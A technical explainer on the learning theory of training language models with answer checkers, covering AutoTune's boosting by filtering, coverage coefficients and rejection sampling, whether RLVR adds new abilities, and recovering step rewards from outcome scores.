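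AutoTune uses filtering to reduce the number of demonstrations, rather than to turn a weak learner into a strong one. Supervised fine-tuning is already a strong learner here, since it reaches any accuracy with enough demonstrations. In Freund's setting, every example arrives with its label, including the many that the filter discards, so boosting by filtering doesn't save labels. AutoTune can run the filter on checks alone and asks the teacher for demonstrations only on the examples that pass.

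### What the theorem guarantees

For models that always write the same trace for the same prompt, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that AutoTune reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using about

- d/ε prompts and
- d demonstrations,

where d is the Natarajan dimension of the class. Both figures leave out factors that are powers of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ, the trace length T and the vocabulary size.

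"Exponentially fewer" describes how the number of demonstrations depends on the accuracy. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε without a checker, but only with a power of log(1/ε) with one. The checker doesn't change the dependence on d, so a very rich class still needs very many demonstrations.

An answer checker reduces the number of demonstrations, but not the number of prompts or the work of attempting them. The proof requires about k^(3/2)/ε times as many prompts as one round of training uses, where k is the number of models. With 43 models, k^(3/2) is about 280, and the paper doesn't specify a further constant. The theorem also bounds the number of checks by the number of prompts, but this holds only up to a logarithmic factor, because a prompt in the 40th batch needs an answer from each of the 39 models trained so far.

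AutoTune also keeps the computational advantage of demonstrations, because it trains every model on full traces and uses answers only to choose prompts. The whole procedure is therefore computationally efficient for classes such as linear thresholds.

### Why the final vote is right

The models that AutoTune trains may well make the same mistakes, so the proof cannot assume their errors are independent. Instead, it uses a *potential function*, a single number that starts small, never rises by much, and equals the quantity of interest at the end.

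After j rounds, r of the j models have solved a given prompt. Assuming that each of the remaining k − j models solves it independently with probability 3/4, one can calculate the chance that at most half of all k models solve it. The potential Φ_j is the average of this chance over all prompts.

At the start no model exists, so Φ₀ is the chance that k tosses of a coin with probability 3/4 of heads give at most k/2 heads. The expected number is 3k/4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

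Φ₀ ≤ e^(−k/8).

This is at most ε/2 if k is at least 8·ln(2/ε). At the end there are no imaginary coins left, and Φ_k is the true share of prompts on which at most half the models are right. The final vote can be wrong only on these prompts, so its error is at most Φ_k.

In between, the potential changes by a simple rule:

Φ_{j+1} = Φ_j + (e_j − 1/4) · A_j.

Here e_j is the new model's error on the prompts the filter selects, and A_j is the average weight of a prompt before filtering. The rule holds because replacing an imaginary coin with a real model matters only on prompts where that vote is decisive, and the filter selects each prompt in proportion to the chance that it is decisive. If the new model is wrong on at most a quarter of the selected prompts, it does at least as well as the coin, so the potential doesn't rise. The real models can be correlated in any way, provided each one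 meets this error limit, because the independent coins are used only to calculate the weights.

A round may also fail because too few prompts pass the filter to train a good model. This tends to happen late, when most results are settled. The learner still adds the resulting model, so the proof must cover the worst case, in which that model is wrong on every selected prompt.

The damage is small because the shortage of prompts is itself evidence that few results are still open. With enough prompts per batch, a shortage is very unlikely unless the filter accepts less than a share ε/(4√k) of them. The potential can then rise by at most that share times the largest weight in the round. Freund had proved that the largest weights of all k rounds add up to no more than 2√k. All the failed rounds together therefore add at most

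2√k · ε/(4√k) = ε/2.

Together with the ε/2 from the start, this keeps the final error at or below ε.

### Where the saving starts

AutoTune trains dozens of models, so it can save demonstrations only when the target error ε is small enough. The theorem's constants aren't stated, so this rough calculation sets them all to one and leaves out the confidence terms and the logarithms that both methods share. Supervised fine-tuning on random prompts then takes d·ln(1/ε)/ε demonstrations. AutoTune runs 8·ln(2/ε) rounds, and the same formula at ε = 1/4 gives the demonstrations needed for each round, which is 4·ln 4·d, or about 5.5d.

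| Target error ε | Rounds | Demonstrations with AutoTune | Demonstrations without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 133d | 23d |
| 0.02 | 37 | 205d | 196d |
| 0.01 | 43 | 238d | 461d |
| 0.001 | 61 | 338d | 6,908d |

In this illustration, AutoTune needs nearly six times as many demonstrations as training without a checker at 90% accuracy, the same number at about 98%, half as many at 99% and a twentieth as many at 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in error adds about 100d demonstrations for AutoTune, while the number needed without a checker grows more than tenfold.

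The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If both methods use a learner that needs only d/ε demonstrations, the rate Li proved optimal for two tokens, a round needs 4d demonstrations and the saving starts at an error of about 0.5%. Neither figure is a prediction for a real language model, but they suggest that the theorem matters most for a model that is already good and has to become very reliable. A developer who is satisfied with 90% accuracy may do better to buy demonstrations for random prompts.

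### What the guarantee assumes

Besides the perfect model and the perfect checker of the formal setting, the theorem assumes that every prompt has exactly one correct answer.

Every round can succeed because the class contains a perfect model. The filter can concentrate on any part of the prompt distribution, and the learner must then find a model that is right on at least three quarters of the selected prompts. The perfect model meets this target whatever the filter selects. If the best model in the class is instead wrong on 2% of prompts, the filter may come to select mainly those prompts as the vote improves, and it may be that no model in the class does well on them.

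The exponential saving can disappear when even the best model makes errors. Balcan and Hanneke studied a learner that can show an expert a set of unlabelled examples and ask for one with a particular label. When the set contains a single example, this query amounts to an answer check. If the best model has error η and the learner wants to come within ε of it, the number of queries is of order d·η²/ε² for a fixed number of possible answers, up to logarithms, and no method can do better. Without such queries, the learner needs on the order of d·η/ε² labelled examples. For η = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, these formulas give 400d queries and 20,000d labelled examples. The saving is still a factor of 50, but the number of queries grows with the square of 1/ε instead of its logarithm.

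Errors in the checker affect the filter directly, since it would count some prompts as solved that aren't, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The vote relies on each prompt having only one correct answer, so that the correct answer wins whenever more than half of the models find it. If a prompt has several correct answers, as when the answer is a program, the correct votes may split. For example, if 60% of the models are right but divide equally among three correct answers, while the other 40% all make the same mistake, the mistake wins with 40% of the vote against 20% for each correct answer.

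The saving also depends on judging the trained model by its final answers alone. It disappears if the model must reproduce the teacher's whole trace, because the checker gives no information about the intermediate tokens.

### Models that sample their answers

A model that samples its tokens may solve a prompt on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single check is weak evidence of whether the model has mastered the prompt. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues changed AutoTune in three ways. The learner samples several answers from each earlier model and counts a prompt as solved only if at least nine tenths of them pass. It trains each new model to an average error of 1/400, instead of 1/4, on the selected prompts. The final system returns an answer from one of its models, picked at random, instead of taking a vote.

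The training target is stricter because the models must be reliable on individual prompts. If a model's average error is 1/400, its error can exceed 1/20 on at most one prompt in 20. This allows for error in estimating accuracy from a few samples.

The guarantee is weaker. On all but a share ε of prompts, the system gives a correct answer with probability at least 3/5, because more than three quarters of the models are right at least four fifths of the time on those prompts (3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5). With ε = 0.01, the system could still be wrong on about 40% of its single attempts, but on 99% of prompts a handful of attempts will probably include a correct answer. The number of demonstrations is about log|Π|, again up to logarithmic factors.

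When a prompt has only one correct answer and each sample gives it with probability at least 3/5, that answer usually wins a majority vote among many samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 230 samples bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1% on such a prompt. Voting doesn't work for tasks with many correct answers, so they need another way to choose among the attempts.

In theory, the rounds also take much more work. The factor 1/ε² in the bound for sampled traces is 160,000 at an error of 1/400, whereas the deterministic bound has a factor of 4 at an error of 1/4. Both are upper bounds, so real training may need far less, but the break-even points in the table above don't apply to models that sample.

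### Why the result is a group of models

A single model would take less compute to run than a vote among 43 models. An obvious plan is to train a first model, then train a second on the prompts the first gets wrong and use it only for those. If the first model fails on 8% of prompts and each later model solves half of what is left, three more models would cut the error to 4%, 2% and then 1%, and log₂(1/ε) models would be enough to reach any error rate ε.

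Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, explain why this plan fails. To use the second model on the right prompts, the system must identify where the first one is wrong. The checker provides this information during training, but there is normally no checker for a new prompt after training. Their setting has only two possible answers, so a system that could identify the first model's errors could reverse those answers and would not need a second model. The second model can't replace the first either, because it trained only on the first one's failures and may be wrong on everything else. A vote avoids the problem because it treats every prompt the same way. This is also why AutoTune includes some solved prompts in each round.

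The plan does work if the checker is still available when the system is in use. A coding system with unit tests can submit the first model's program and turn to the second model only if the tests fail. But a new mathematics problem has no stored answer to check against.

Voting has other drawbacks besides the extra compute. The models behind the winning answer may have reached it by different routes, so the system has no single line of reasoning to show. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that a vote can produce an answer that no model would give. If three models rank items as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so voting on each pair gives a cycle instead of a ranking. AutoTune avoids this problem because it votes on whole answers, but long answers may vary so much that none gets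 many votes.

Braverman and colleagues also show that a single model is enough in some cases. In their setting, the learner proposes one model from the class each time and receives a random prompt on which that model is wrong, together with the right answer. For a finite class of Littlestone dimension L, the learner finds an acceptable model after about L such corrections on average, up to a constant factor. Since L is at most log₂|Π|, this takes at most a constant factor more corrections than halving. But L can be far larger than d, and the general method must compute over the whole class, so it doesn't replace AutoTune for large models.

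### Learning from counterexamples

The idea behind these methods dates to the late 1980s, when Dana Angluin introduced a form of learning in which the learner proposes a complete hypothesis. The environment either accepts it or returns a *counterexample*, a case the hypothesis gets wrong, along with the correct answer. Angluin called such a proposal an *equivalence query*.

A counterexample is more informative than a random example because it always reveals an error in the learner's hypothesis. How informative it is depends on who chooses it. Braverman and colleagues consider n points, exactly one of which is positive, and a learner whose every hypothesis must name one point as the positive one. An opponent can answer each wrong guess with the guessed point itself, which rules out only that point, and so force n − 1 queries. If the counterexample is chosen at random instead, it is equally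 likely to be the guessed point or the true one, and the learner finds the true one after a few queries on average. A learner that may propose any hypothesis can do better still by proposing that all points are negative, since the only possible counterexample is then the positive point. Halving also uses this freedom, because a plurality vote need not match any model in the class.

A learner with a checker and a teacher can produce its own random counterexamples by drawing random prompts until the checker rejects its answer, then asking the teacher to solve that prompt. *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) describes how to imitate an equivalence query without a checker, by drawing about 1/ε random labelled examples and looking for one that contradicts the hypothesis. If the labels were demonstrations, each counterexample would take about 1/ε of them. A learner with a checker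 needs only one demonstration per counterexample, along with about 1/ε checks, and this is the source of the exponential saving.

If the answer checker works without a teacher, the learner gets a counterexample but not its correct answer. Braverman and colleagues found that with k possible answers, this can increase the number of queries by a factor of order k·log k, and that for some classes this increase is unavoidable.

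Głuch and Urbanke had proved the closest forerunner of the AutoTune theorem five years earlier, for single binary labels. With random counterexamples, their learner needs of order d·log⁹(1/ε) queries, where ordinary learning needs d/ε examples. The ninth power makes the bound useless at realistic accuracies. At ε = 0.01, with base-2 logarithms, log⁹(1/ε) is about 25 million. They wrote that they had aimed for a simple proof, and they believed the true number is of order d·log(1/ε). AutoTune comes close to this, apart from the logarithms of T, the vocabulary size and the failure probability.

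Their exponent is large partly because an equivalence query returns only mistakes. Like AutoTune, their learner also needs examples that the current vote gets right, so that later models don't make the vote wrong on them. To get these, it submits versions of the vote with the predictions reversed on part of the input space, so that correct predictions there become errors and can be returned as counterexamples. A learner with an answer checker doesn't need to do this, because it can use the checker to sort random prompts into solved and unsolved ones.

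### Why the limits of active learning don't apply

An active learner also chooses which examples an expert labels, but theorists have known for two decades that this often gains almost nothing. AutoTune seems to contradict those results because it needs no special structure in the class or the prompts.

Suppose prompts are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there are two classes of rules for answering them. In the first class, the answer is 1 above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. An active learner can ask for the label at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the threshold, and so on. It can locate the threshold to within 1% using seven labels, while a learner given random examples would need on the order of a hundred.

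In the second class, the answer is 1 only inside an unknown interval. Suppose the interval covers 2% of the range. There are 50 side-by-side places where it could be, and as long as the learner has seen only zeros, each label rules out only one of them. If the interval covers 0.2%, there are 500 places. Even with well-chosen questions, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does with random examples.

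Most classes of interest behave like the intervals, according to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014). The paper measures difficulty by the *star number*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one base rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input and on none of the others. The star number is infinite for intervals, because the base rule can answer 0 on every chosen input and a tiny interval around any one of them changes only that answer. For thresholds it is 2.

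In the interval problem, a learner with a checker can start by answering 0 everywhere and run the checker on random prompts. The first rejection comes after 50 checks on average and gives the learner a point inside the interval. Two searches by repeated halving then find the two ends. The learner does as much searching as before, but uses checks for most of it.

With two possible answers, a check carries the same information as a label, so the lower bounds for active learning would count all 50 of these checks. AutoTune doesn't break those bounds, because its total number of queries is still at least on the order of 1/ε for such a class. Rajaraman and colleagues count checks and demonstrations separately, and the bounds don't set a minimum number of demonstrations. Whether the exponential saving is worthwhile therefore depends on how much cheaper it is to generate and check an answer than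 to obtain a demonstration.

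## What can an answer checker achieve without a teacher?

A learner with a checker but no teacher can only select among its own attempts, so what it can achieve depends on how often the starting model is right.

### The coverage coefficient

Rajaraman and colleagues measure this with the *coverage coefficient* C, the number such that the starting model writes the correct trace with probability at least 1/C on each prompt:

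π₀(y\* | x) ≥ 1/C for every prompt x.

Here π₀ is the starting model and y\* is the trace that the perfect model π\* would write. A perfect starting model has C = 1. If C = 1,000, the model may need about a thousand attempts to write one correct trace on its hardest prompts.

The coverage condition applies to the whole trace. Random guessing answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but it reproduces a correct trace of 100 binary tokens only about once in 10^30 attempts. The condition must also hold on every prompt, so C is infinite if the model has no chance of producing the correct trace on even one prompt. A more general version of the baseline result below allows coverage to fail on a small share of prompts.

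### Training on accepted attempts

The simplest method uses the starting model as its own teacher. It has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, the learner samples about C traces from the starting model, times a logarithmic factor that makes a miss unlikely.
2. It throws away every trace with a wrong answer, and every trace that the starting model writes with probability below 1/C.
3. It looks for a model in the class Π whose own trace is among the remaining ones on every prompt.

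This is a form of *rejection sampling*. The logarithmic factor matters because C attempts have only about a 63% chance of including a correct trace, while 7C attempts have about a 99.9% chance.

The probability filter in the second step keeps the lists short. At most C traces can each have a probability of 1/C or more, so each prompt's list has at most C traces. The correct trace is one of them, but others may reach the right answer through wrong steps. The theorem still holds because success depends only on the final answer, so the trained model may reproduce any trace on the list.

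Since the lists are short, C affects the number of prompts only through its logarithm. The learner needs about d/ε prompts, as it would with demonstrations, and generates about

d·C/ε

traces. For a class complexity of d = 100, a coverage coefficient of C = 1,000 and a target error of ε = 0.001, that is 100,000 prompts with 1,000 attempts each, or 10^8 traces. This counts only generation, not the work of finding a model that fits all the lists.

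Developers already use this loop of generating traces, filtering them and retraining. Rajaraman and colleagues cite ReST, a self-training method from 2023, and the distillation stage of DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

### Paying for coverage only once

The baseline spends C attempts on every prompt, including those that a partly trained model could already solve. AutoTune.RL avoids this by using rejection sampling in place of the teacher in AutoTune. It samples C traces only for the prompts that pass the filter, of which each round needs about d. For the rest, it needs just one attempt from each earlier model. The total is about

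d·C + d/ε

traces. In the example, this is 10^5 + 10^5 = 2 × 10^5 instead of 10^8, ignoring constants and logarithms. In general, the formulas give a saving by a factor of 1/(ε + 1/C), which can't exceed either C or 1/ε. A model that already solves every prompt one time in three has little to gain.

Constants and logarithms reduce the 500-fold saving to about twofold in the worst case that the proof allows. By the rough accounting used above for AutoTune, an error of 0.001 takes 61 rounds. Sorting the prompts can then take about 80,000·d/ε traces, because the filter may accept very few prompts and each prompt needs an answer from about 30 earlier models on average. The baseline also has logarithms, which multiply its total by about 170. The number of traces needed for sorting doesn't grow with C, however, so for much larger C the saving approaches 20-fold, the same as for demonstrations.

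Practical systems use simpler filters. DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system from 2025, drops prompts on which all attempts succeed or all fail. Rajaraman and colleagues regard this as a heuristic version of their filter.

Neither method helps with prompts far beyond the starting model. AutoTune.RL gets no accepted traces for them and leaves them unsolved.

### Is good coverage necessary?

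Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a better algorithm could do without coverage. They studied learners that can use the starting model only by sampling from it. These learners can use data efficiently even when coverage is poor, but coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of every algorithm in the paper's framework. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches this limit.

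The limit depends on how the learner is allowed to use the model. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) finds that it applies to learners that must start every trace from the beginning, but not to every learner. A learner that can restart from a chosen point mid-trace has more options.

Good coverage comes from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token prediction implicitly pushes a model towards good coverage, and that coverage predicts later success better than *cross-entropy*, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A model's average prediction error can grow with the length of the text even when its chance of writing a good response is already high enough for a checker to use.

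*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also found in experiments that the starting model's probability of producing the desired output strongly affected whether training with a reward only for complete success worked. When that probability was zero, the model did not learn the new behaviour. A low probability is no obstacle in theory, but it can cause trouble in practice. With C = 200, for example, a model may write the correct trace on only 0.5% of its attempts. In groups of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, only about 8% of groups would then contain a correct trace. More attempts per prompt would help such a model, but not one that starts with a probability of zero.

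### How coverage shrinks with length

Suppose a model gets each step of a trace right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. It completes a 10-step trace without error 35% of the time, and a 200-step trace about 7 times in 10 billion (0.9^200). The coverage coefficient rises from about 3 to about 1.4 billion, although the model's accuracy per step is the same.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "multiplicative barrier" and argues that training on solvable problems can overcome it. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If training on short problems raises the per-step success rate from 90% to 99%, the success rate on 200-step traces rises from 7 in 10 billion to 13%. The improvement carries over only if the long problems use the same steps as the short ones.

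A learner that could detect a wrong step at once and retry only that step would need about 222 step attempts to complete the 200 steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) build on a similar idea in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*. They assume that a model can learn to propose a good next step with some fixed probability, and to return to the last correct step after a dead end. Under these assumptions, their method, a search with backtracking, learns efficiently, and they argue that existing methods, including reinforcement learning, can fail. Their method uses a validator that judges the reasoning as well as the answer, so it gets more feedback than an answer checker gives.

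### Learning short blocks and joining them

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, the June 2026 sequel, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner can build up coverage of long problems from short ones. Their proof covers *semiautomata*, which work like the finite automata that Altabaa and colleagues simulated, but give their final state as the answer instead of accepting or rejecting. For example, a semiautomaton can keep the last digit of a running sum. If it starts at 3 and reads 4, 8 and 5, it passes through the states 7, 5 and 0, which form the trace.

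The machine's next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol. Any stretch of a long problem is therefore itself a short problem of the same kind, starting from the state the machine has reached.

Their method, AutoLearn.RL, cuts a problem of length T into blocks of length B. In the example with 200 steps, the learner might use 20 blocks of 10 steps. It samples attempts at the first block until the checker accepts the state at the end, then starts the second block from that state, and repeats this for each remaining block. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a block takes about three attempts, and all 20 blocks take fewer than 60 attempts on average. Without the blocks, the learner would need about 1.4 billion attempts at the full problem.

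The accepted states turn one long problem into 20 short ones with known starting points and answers. The learner selects some of these, trains models on them by rejection sampling, and chains the models so that each block starts where the last one ended. Errors add up along the chain, so to get the 200-step answer right at least three quarters of the time, the learner needs an error of at most 1 in 80 per block. It achieves this by boosting, using a number of models that grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. A second layer of boosting then reduces the error on full problems to ε.

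If C_B is the coverage coefficient for blocks of length B, the learner needs at most about

d/ε + d·C_B·T/B

checks, up to logarithms. Rejection sampling on full problems depends on C_T, which can be as large as C_B^(T/B). The method thus replaces an exponential dependence on the number of blocks with a linear one.

This requires a stronger checker than the one in the first paper, because it has to test a guess for the state after any step, not only the last. On the cookie problem, it would have to confirm the 8 dozen and the 96 cookies as well as the final 6, and a stored final answer isn't enough for this. In effect, the learner gets a step grade at the end of every block. The result also assumes that each state contains everything that matters from earlier steps, whereas a language model can refer back to any part of its text. Rajaraman and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by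 letting a state represent a block of several tokens.

### Asking a teacher for single states

The same paper has a second result, for a learner with a teacher who reveals one state at a time. Any method that asks for full traces needs on the order of d·T states. With *AutoLearn*, the number grows with T only as

2^{O(√log T)},

up to smaller logarithmic terms in the exponent. This is slower than any fixed power of T.

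A simpler version with one layer of blocks also improves on full traces. Suppose the learner divides the problem into T/B blocks of length B. It needs about d·B states to train on full traces of selected blocks, and about d·T/B to choose those blocks. The sum is smallest when B is √T. For T = 65,536, the total is about 512d states, compared with 65,536d for full traces.

AutoLearn divides the blocks again. At this length, it would cut the problem into 16 blocks of 4,096 steps, each into 16 blocks of 256, then into blocks of 16 and finally into single steps. It trains models only on the single steps and builds everything else by voting and chaining. It passes on at most one block from each longer block, so the number of examples doesn't multiply by 16 at each level.

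Whether this saves money depends on how the teacher finds a state. If the teacher has to work through every step to find the state at step 50,000, the learner might as well get the full trace. For running sums and some other semiautomata, parallel computers can find a late state much faster than by going through the steps in order.

### When a correct step improves the odds

AutoTune.RL and AutoLearn.RL search for models that fit all the accepted traces. In practice, RLVR makes many small updates that each shift the model towards the accepted attempts. This incremental process can fail even when coverage is good.

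Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, studied a model that already has a fixed set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. They compare the probability of an accepted answer when the model uses a given skill at a given step with the probability when it doesn't. The ratio of the two is the *task-advantage ratio* ρ. The average update towards the skill is proportional to

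1 − 1/ρ.

If the checker accepts 60% of attempts that use the skill and 40% of those that don't, ρ is 1.5 and training reinforces the skill. If the percentages are reversed, training suppresses the skill, even if it is part of the correct method.

When the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, RLVR learns the correct sequence. The number of updates it needs grows with the square of the trace length, up to a logarithmic factor, and in proportion to 1 + 1/α. For example, if each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer, α is at least 1 at any trace length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of updates.

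*Parity* problems lack this gradual advantage. In one version, the input is a string of bits, and the task is to determine whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. The model goes through the string and decides whether to count each bit. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, and choosing correctly for one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct. For d bits and a starting model that chooses at random, Barzilai and colleagues found α = 1/2^(d−1), which is about 2 in a quadrillion for 50 bits. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with d.

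They doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, because a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. But they also give a very simple task on which starting from a poor model leads training in the wrong direction.

The prompt in this task is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt. It also accepts 2, 2, but only after the prompt 1. The best strategy is to always write 1, which succeeds every time. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position. If its first digit is 1, the checker accepts with probability p. If its first digit is 2, the checker accepts with probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. If p starts above 1/3, training converges to always writing 1; if it starts below, training converges to always writing 2, which succeeds only half the time.

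At p = 0.3, the starting model writes the correct pair on 9% of its attempts, so C is only about 11. A learner that collected the accepted pairs and looked for a constant rule that works on both prompts would find the perfect strategy immediately. So the failure occurs despite good coverage, because training reinforces whatever succeeds more often on average.

### How a few long demonstrations help

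*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity becomes learnable if the training data contains some worked solutions. In the paper's version of the task, the answer depends on all the bits. A few examples give the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from scratch on strings of 50 bits, with full traces in a quarter of the examples. After about 10 million examples of next-token prediction, a model still did no better than guessing when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled its tokens instead, it wrote a long, correct trace about a quarter of the time and a short guess otherwise. Its coverage coefficient was about 4, compared with an extremely large number for a model that had seen no traces.

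Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% within a few updates, because long traces are almost always right and short guesses are right half the time. If a share p of the attempts is long, the share among the accepted ones is

2p/(1 + p).

A model trained on the accepted attempts starts the next round with this share of long traces. From 25%, the share rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Once it exceeds a third, the long trace is the most likely continuation, so the model gets every answer right if it always picks the most likely continuation instead of sampling. Starting from 1%, the share passes a third after six rounds.

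Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the whole process takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits, as long as the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small. Their theorem uses a reward that checks the whole trace. In the experiments, checking only the final answer usually worked as well, although one algorithm became unstable when it sampled very randomly. Reinforcement learning could also fail if it started before the model had learned the long traces well enough.

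The model learned the method for computing parity from a minority of examples during next-token prediction, not from the answer checker. Reinforcement learning then made the model use that method every time. Its responses grew longer during training because the method that worked required long responses.

### Does RLVR add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR on real language models does more than this. They usually test it with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for large k roughly measures what the model can solve at all.

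Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model initially solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%. Its pass@1 is 26%, but in 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If, after training, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second, pass@1 rises to 50% while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR did better than their starting models on a single attempt but worse when k was large. They concluded that RLVR mostly reweights what a model can already do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, and cites several other studies that see RLVR as sharpening existing behaviour. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who concluded instead that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve more problems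 and keeps it ahead of the starting model.

The theory gives a reason to expect reweighting, because standard RLVR can reinforce only what the model already writes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that training can make the model's attempts more alike, so that rare solutions disappear. It proposes a curriculum as a remedy.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that RLVR does add abilities. It followed individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others were no longer solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. A fall in the total therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. When the researchers restricted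 updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both benchmarks. Updates on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it.

Still, a model that fails a problem 256 times may be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, one side can call this a new ability and the other a more reliable old one. The multiplicative barrier makes the distinction even harder to draw. On a 200-step problem, the success rate can rise from 7 in 10 billion to 13% just because the model becomes more reliable at steps it already knew, but nobody would have seen a correct solution before training.

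The evidence suggests that standard RLVR mainly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Models also become able to solve some new problems in practice and lose the ability to solve others. The balance depends on which problems they train on and for how long.

Developers may be able to avoid some of the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting the prompts that the starting model solves only occasionally, and attributes most of its method's advantage to not losing them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the KimiPO method preserves coverage while bringing the average reward within ε of the best possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of updates required grows with the fourth root of the starting model's coverage coefficient, so a coefficient 10,000 times larger requires about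 ten times as many updates.

Preserving coverage doesn't extend it to problems the model couldn't already solve. To extend it, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* suggests distillation, process supervision, curricula, search and tools. A teacher may need to provide only a few demonstrations. If these raise the success rate on a type of problem from practically zero to 1%, the learner can expect one accepted trace per hundred attempts and can continue training with the checker alone.

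## Is one score per solution weaker than a score for every step?

Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps, gets step 4 wrong, and so reaches a wrong answer. An answer checker rejects the solution, but any combination of one or more wrong steps could have caused the rejection, which leaves 1,023 possibilities. A grade for each step would identify step 4 as the error. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a final score is called the *credit assignment problem*, and it is the main argument for process supervision in the sense of grading each step.

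A learner with many scored solutions can better locate errors by comparing them. If a passing solution and a failing one differ only in step 4, the error must be in that step. The efficiency of outcome supervision therefore depends on how many solutions the learner needs to make enough of these comparisons.

### Recovering step scores from totals

Jia and colleagues treat credit assignment as an estimation problem. Each step earns a reward that depends on the *state*, meaning everything that matters about the solution so far, and on the *action*, the step the model writes next. A process learner receives all H step rewards, while an outcome learner receives only their sum R, which lies between 0 and 1. Both learn only from a fixed set of solutions written by an earlier model.

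The outcome learner picks the reward function r that best explains the totals. It minimises

Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )²

over the scored solutions, where s is a state and a an action. This is ordinary least squares. The learner uses half of its data for the fit, labels every step in the other half with the fitted rewards, and then runs any training method that expects step rewards.

Suppose a solution has two steps. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the state after the first step is the same either way. The data contain AC with a score of 0.9, AD with 0.5 and BC with 0.6. Replacing C with D lowers the score by 0.4, so BD must score 0.2, even though BD isn't in the data. The total scores don't determine the reward for each step, since adding 0.1 to both first-step rewards and subtracting 0.1 from both second-step rewards changes no total. But the learner can still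 rank all four solutions correctly.

### Two measures of coverage

The fitted rewards have to be accurate on solutions by the model in training, and these differ from the solutions in the data. *Concentrability* measures the difference. Let π be the new model and π_off the model that wrote the data. The state-action version compares how often the two models take a particular step in a particular state:

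C_sa = max over (s, a) of P_π(s, a) / P_off(s, a).

The trajectory version compares how often they write a particular solution τ from beginning to end:

C_traj = max over τ of P_π(τ) / P_off(τ).

Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The old model chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. At each step, the new model takes that option twice as often as the old one, so C_sa = 2. The new model always writes the same solution, which the old model writes on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, so C_traj is about a million. C_sa never exceeds C_traj, because a step's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all solutions that contain it. A starting model's coverage coefficient is a trajectory coefficient because it concerns whole traces.

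A least-squares fit to totals guarantees accuracy only for whole solutions, so one might expect the learner to need data in proportion to C_traj. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues replaces this with C_sa. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the average score of a model π by at most

H^{3/2} · √( C_sa · ln(M/δ) / n ),

up to a constant factor, where n is the number of scored solutions and M the number of candidate reward functions. For an error of ε, the learner thus needs about H³·C_sa·ln(M/δ)/ε² solutions, where the direct argument gives C_traj·ln(M/δ)/ε².

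In the example with two options per step, and with all constants set to one, H³·C_sa is 16,000 at 20 steps and C_traj is about a million. At 50 steps they are 250,000 and about 10¹⁵. At ten steps the direct argument gives the smaller number, so the theorem improves on it only for longer solutions.

### Why errors in the fit stay harmless

The proof is difficult because errors at different steps can cancel. The fitted reward might be 0.3 too high at step 2 and 0.3 too low at step 7 and still match every total in the data. A new model whose solutions were affected by only one of these errors would then get a misleading score.

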